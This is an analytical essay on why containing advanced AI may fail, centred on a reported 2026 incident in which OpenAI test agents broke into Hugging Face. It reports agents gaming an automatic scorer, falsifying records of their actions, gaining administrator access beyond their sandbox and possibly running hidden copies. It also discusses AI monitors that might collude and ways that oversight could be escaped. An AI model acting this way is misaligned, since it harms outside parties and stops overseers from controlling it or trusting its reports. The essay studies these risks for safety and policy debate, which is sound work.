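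The comparison with aviation is also misleading because AI models can get better at finding their developers' mistakes, whereas aircraft do not get better at finding the maintenance crew's. Suppose a developer cuts its lapses from ten a year to one, while the chance that its newest model turns a lapse into a permanent disaster rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The yearly risk of disaster has still grown tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this as a widening gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. They point out that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, since safeguards may have been more than adequate to begin with. But it does make a falling number of lapses poor evidence of safety unless somebody also measures what the models could do with a lapse.

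### Whether a failure would be final

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that capable models exploit lapses, but much weaker evidence that the harm will be permanent. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) called the Hugging Face breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and warned that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

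Sienicki and Sienicki separate the steps by which a failure could become a catastrophe that ends humanity's future: the failure causes real harm, the harm spreads, people's attempts to stop it fail, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. OpenAI's agents reached the first two steps, harming outsiders and spreading through another company's systems, before people stopped them. A slower route may be harder to interrupt, because if institutions hand over decisions gradually, people could permanently lose control of the future without any one disaster to alert them.

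Pessimists cannot use any accident that people survive to prove that a later one will be fatal. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn many things from weaker systems, but the most dangerous problems may appear only once an AI is able to win. Steven Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the book's comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate Mars in their tests, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something they failed to anticipate.

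*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dwell on accidents and never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Ignoring these successes makes sense if AI has a single threshold beyond which everyone dies, but the review argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest one. In the same discussion, a commenter who expects a sharp change once an AI could confidently take over admits that the dispute may come down to "a brute difference in intuition". Anyone who shares the commenter's intuition should put little weight on a record of recoverable failures. Others can reasonably treat that record as evidence, but only about systems similar to those that produced it.

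Recoverable failures also help only if people respond to them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favors halting AI development, lists what must be true for a shock to change policy. The shock must come early enough, and people must feel it, find it surprising, and blame AI for it. They must also want less AI development afterwards, and a suitable policy must be ready.

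The Hugging Face attack was surprising, and blame was easy to assign because OpenAI confirmed what its models had done. But it injured nobody, so most people had little reason to feel affected. Developers still changed their test procedures, a stronger response than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw after earlier warnings.

### Physical isolation and AI guards

After the attack, several security specialists argued for simpler barriers. The researcher Martin Boone said that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet, according to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports a similar view from experts who think ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the best hacking models.

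Physical isolation does need less discipline. An inspector can see that a cable is missing, and nobody can restore it by changing a setting. But people still have to bring software in and take results out, and they can get careless about both. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, probably arrived on a USB stick. Isolation also ends when a developer releases the model, because customers need access to it. It suits tests, and perhaps research on models too dangerous to sell, but it cannot protect anyone from a model in wide use.

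AI monitors could take over some of the work that people do badly, such as refusing dangerous commands, but people would have to trust them. METR's and Redwood Research's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, to help analyze the agents' transcripts. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have detected one. They also found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to misconduct, and none did so.

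Those agents were trying to pass a test, so a model assigned to guard other systems might behave better. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to coordinate with each other instead of policing each other on people's behalf. If he is right, AI guards will be useful against careless staff and weaker models but unreliable against the systems that worry him most. Developers can limit how much they have to trust a guard by giving it only the power to block actions and by keeping fixed rules that no model can waive.

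The pessimistic argument fails as a proof because neither a steady failure rate nor an unlimited period of danger is certain. But it is still a strong argument against relying indefinitely on containment for systems that get better at exploiting mistakes faster than people get better at avoiding them.

### Rival lessons from the Hugging Face attack

Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents had worked out how to get every answer in the test before they attacked. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents ended their own runs early to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Cotra expected that within six months, the best agents would probably be able to run hidden copies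 of themselves inside an AI company. Those copies could then weaken the company's security and recruit its newer models.

Cotra's 50% is a judgment of how far the agents had come, not a probability, and there is no agreed scale for measuring this. The concern about hidden copies is more concrete. OpenAI reported that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and 19. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the public evidence does not rule out hidden copies, though he doubted there had been any.

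Many security specialists saw the incident as a more ordinary security failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a "major security operational failure". Browser makers assume that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau thinks OpenAI did not assume this. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance describes "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that nobody seemed to be monitoring. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own deflects some of the blame from the company, even though people had chosen to switch off the safeguards.

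Horatau and Cotra disagree less than their language suggests. Horatau explains how the attack became possible, while Cotra worries mainly about what later agents will try. The AI critic Gary Marcus combined the two views in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He stressed that the models' usual protections were off and that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, but he still called for developers to slow down or pause.

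Better isolation and monitoring would very probably have stopped this attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had ample expertise and six weeks of warnings and still did not put those measures in place in time. The specialists' case is also weaker against agents that falsify records, because their main backup for a broken sandbox is monitoring, which depends on trustworthy records.

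A third response is to prepare society for failures that nobody prevents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had argued for resilience in 2024. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that resilience matters because safeguards on models are neither mandatory nor failsafe, so some harm will get past them.

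Resilience works no matter who made the mistake. A hospital that can run without its network is safer whether the attacker is an escaped model, a criminal or a state. But institutions have to build resilience, and they often don't. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and that societies have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater.

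Pessimists would add that no preparation helps against a superintelligence that can kill everyone at once. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would overcome the organizations and procedures that slow AI's effects on society. Their doubt is plausible for a new medicine, which has to go through clinical trials. It is less clearly justified for an AI doing harm, since OpenAI's agents needed nobody's approval to enter Hugging Face.

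### Pauses, treaties and capability limits

MIRI's own remedy is to halt the development of more powerful AI. Support for a milder measure has grown inside the industry. Platformer reported that in July 2026, nearly 1,400 technology company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

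A halt would also depend on fallible institutions. It would have to last as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI, and inspectors would miss some violations. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. An argument that any imperfect safeguard must eventually fail would also apply to the halt MIRI proposes.

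The options differ in how much time people have to notice and fix a mistake before it does permanent harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the tests restarting, before staff noticed. But a company that secretly breaks a pause on training has to gather thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months before it has anything dangerous. The table compares how each option might fail.

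| Option | How people might carry it out badly | What could follow | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a dangerous model | Someone leaves a connection open | The model acts within hours or days | Poor without live monitoring |
| Pausing the training of stronger models | A developer trains one in secret | A stronger model exists months later | Fairly good while training needs large data centers |
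| A treaty | A government signs but does not enforce it | Its companies pull ahead of those that comply | Depends on inspectors' access |
| Agreed capability limits | Tests underestimate a model | Developers treat a dangerous model as permitted | Poor, because nobody knows there is a problem |
| Resilience | Governments spend too little | Each incident does more damage | Good, because the shortfall is visible beforehand |

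A pause probably fails more safely than any other measure meant to prevent a catastrophe, provided that it starts before anyone has built the dangerous system. Until then, a missed inspection can still be made up months later. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, since smaller projects are easier to hide. A pause can also fail badly if only the cautious developers obey it, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause alone.

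A treaty can support a pause by giving inspectors access and making it easier for each side to believe the other is complying. Without inspections, it is little more than a promise. Capability limits are easier to accept than a full pause because developers can keep working below the limit, but someone has to measure how capable each model is. If a test underestimates a dangerous model, that model already exists and everyone believes it is safe, so they are relying on containment to prevent harm without realizing it.

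Containment would still be necessary under all of these options. Even during a pause, developers would have to guard the models they had already trained. But the threat would no longer be growing, so they would have time to reduce their failure rate.

### When partial enforcement helps

A partly enforced safeguard is worth having if each bit of enforcement prevents some harm by itself. For example, smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of export-controlled chips into China, but each chip that officials stop is one fewer to train a model with. Backup systems in hospitals also help even if only some hospitals have them. Partial enforcement does much less to protect model weights, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

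A partial safeguard can also do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose it stops a share s of disasters, and people who rely on it take k times as much risk as they otherwise would. The remaining risk is (1 − s)k times what it was without the safeguard, so the safeguard helps only if k is less than 1/(1 − s). A monitor that stops half of all escapes increases the risk if the developer responds by running more than twice as many dangerous tests. For a monitor that stops 90%, the threshold is ten times as many.

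Developers do take more risk when they trust a barrier. If they had known their sandboxes leaked, they could have run fewer hacking tests or kept some of the models' protections on.

Governments may make the same mistake with a weak treaty. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that efforts to build resilience can distract from prevention, and a government that has signed an agreement may similarly feel that it has dealt with the problem. But a weak agreement can train inspectors and establish contacts that a stronger one would need, and the same essay acknowledges that effective governance may come through many imperfect steps. Negotiators could reduce the risk of false confidence by having inspectors publish what they could not check, such as how many large data centers they were refused permission to visit.
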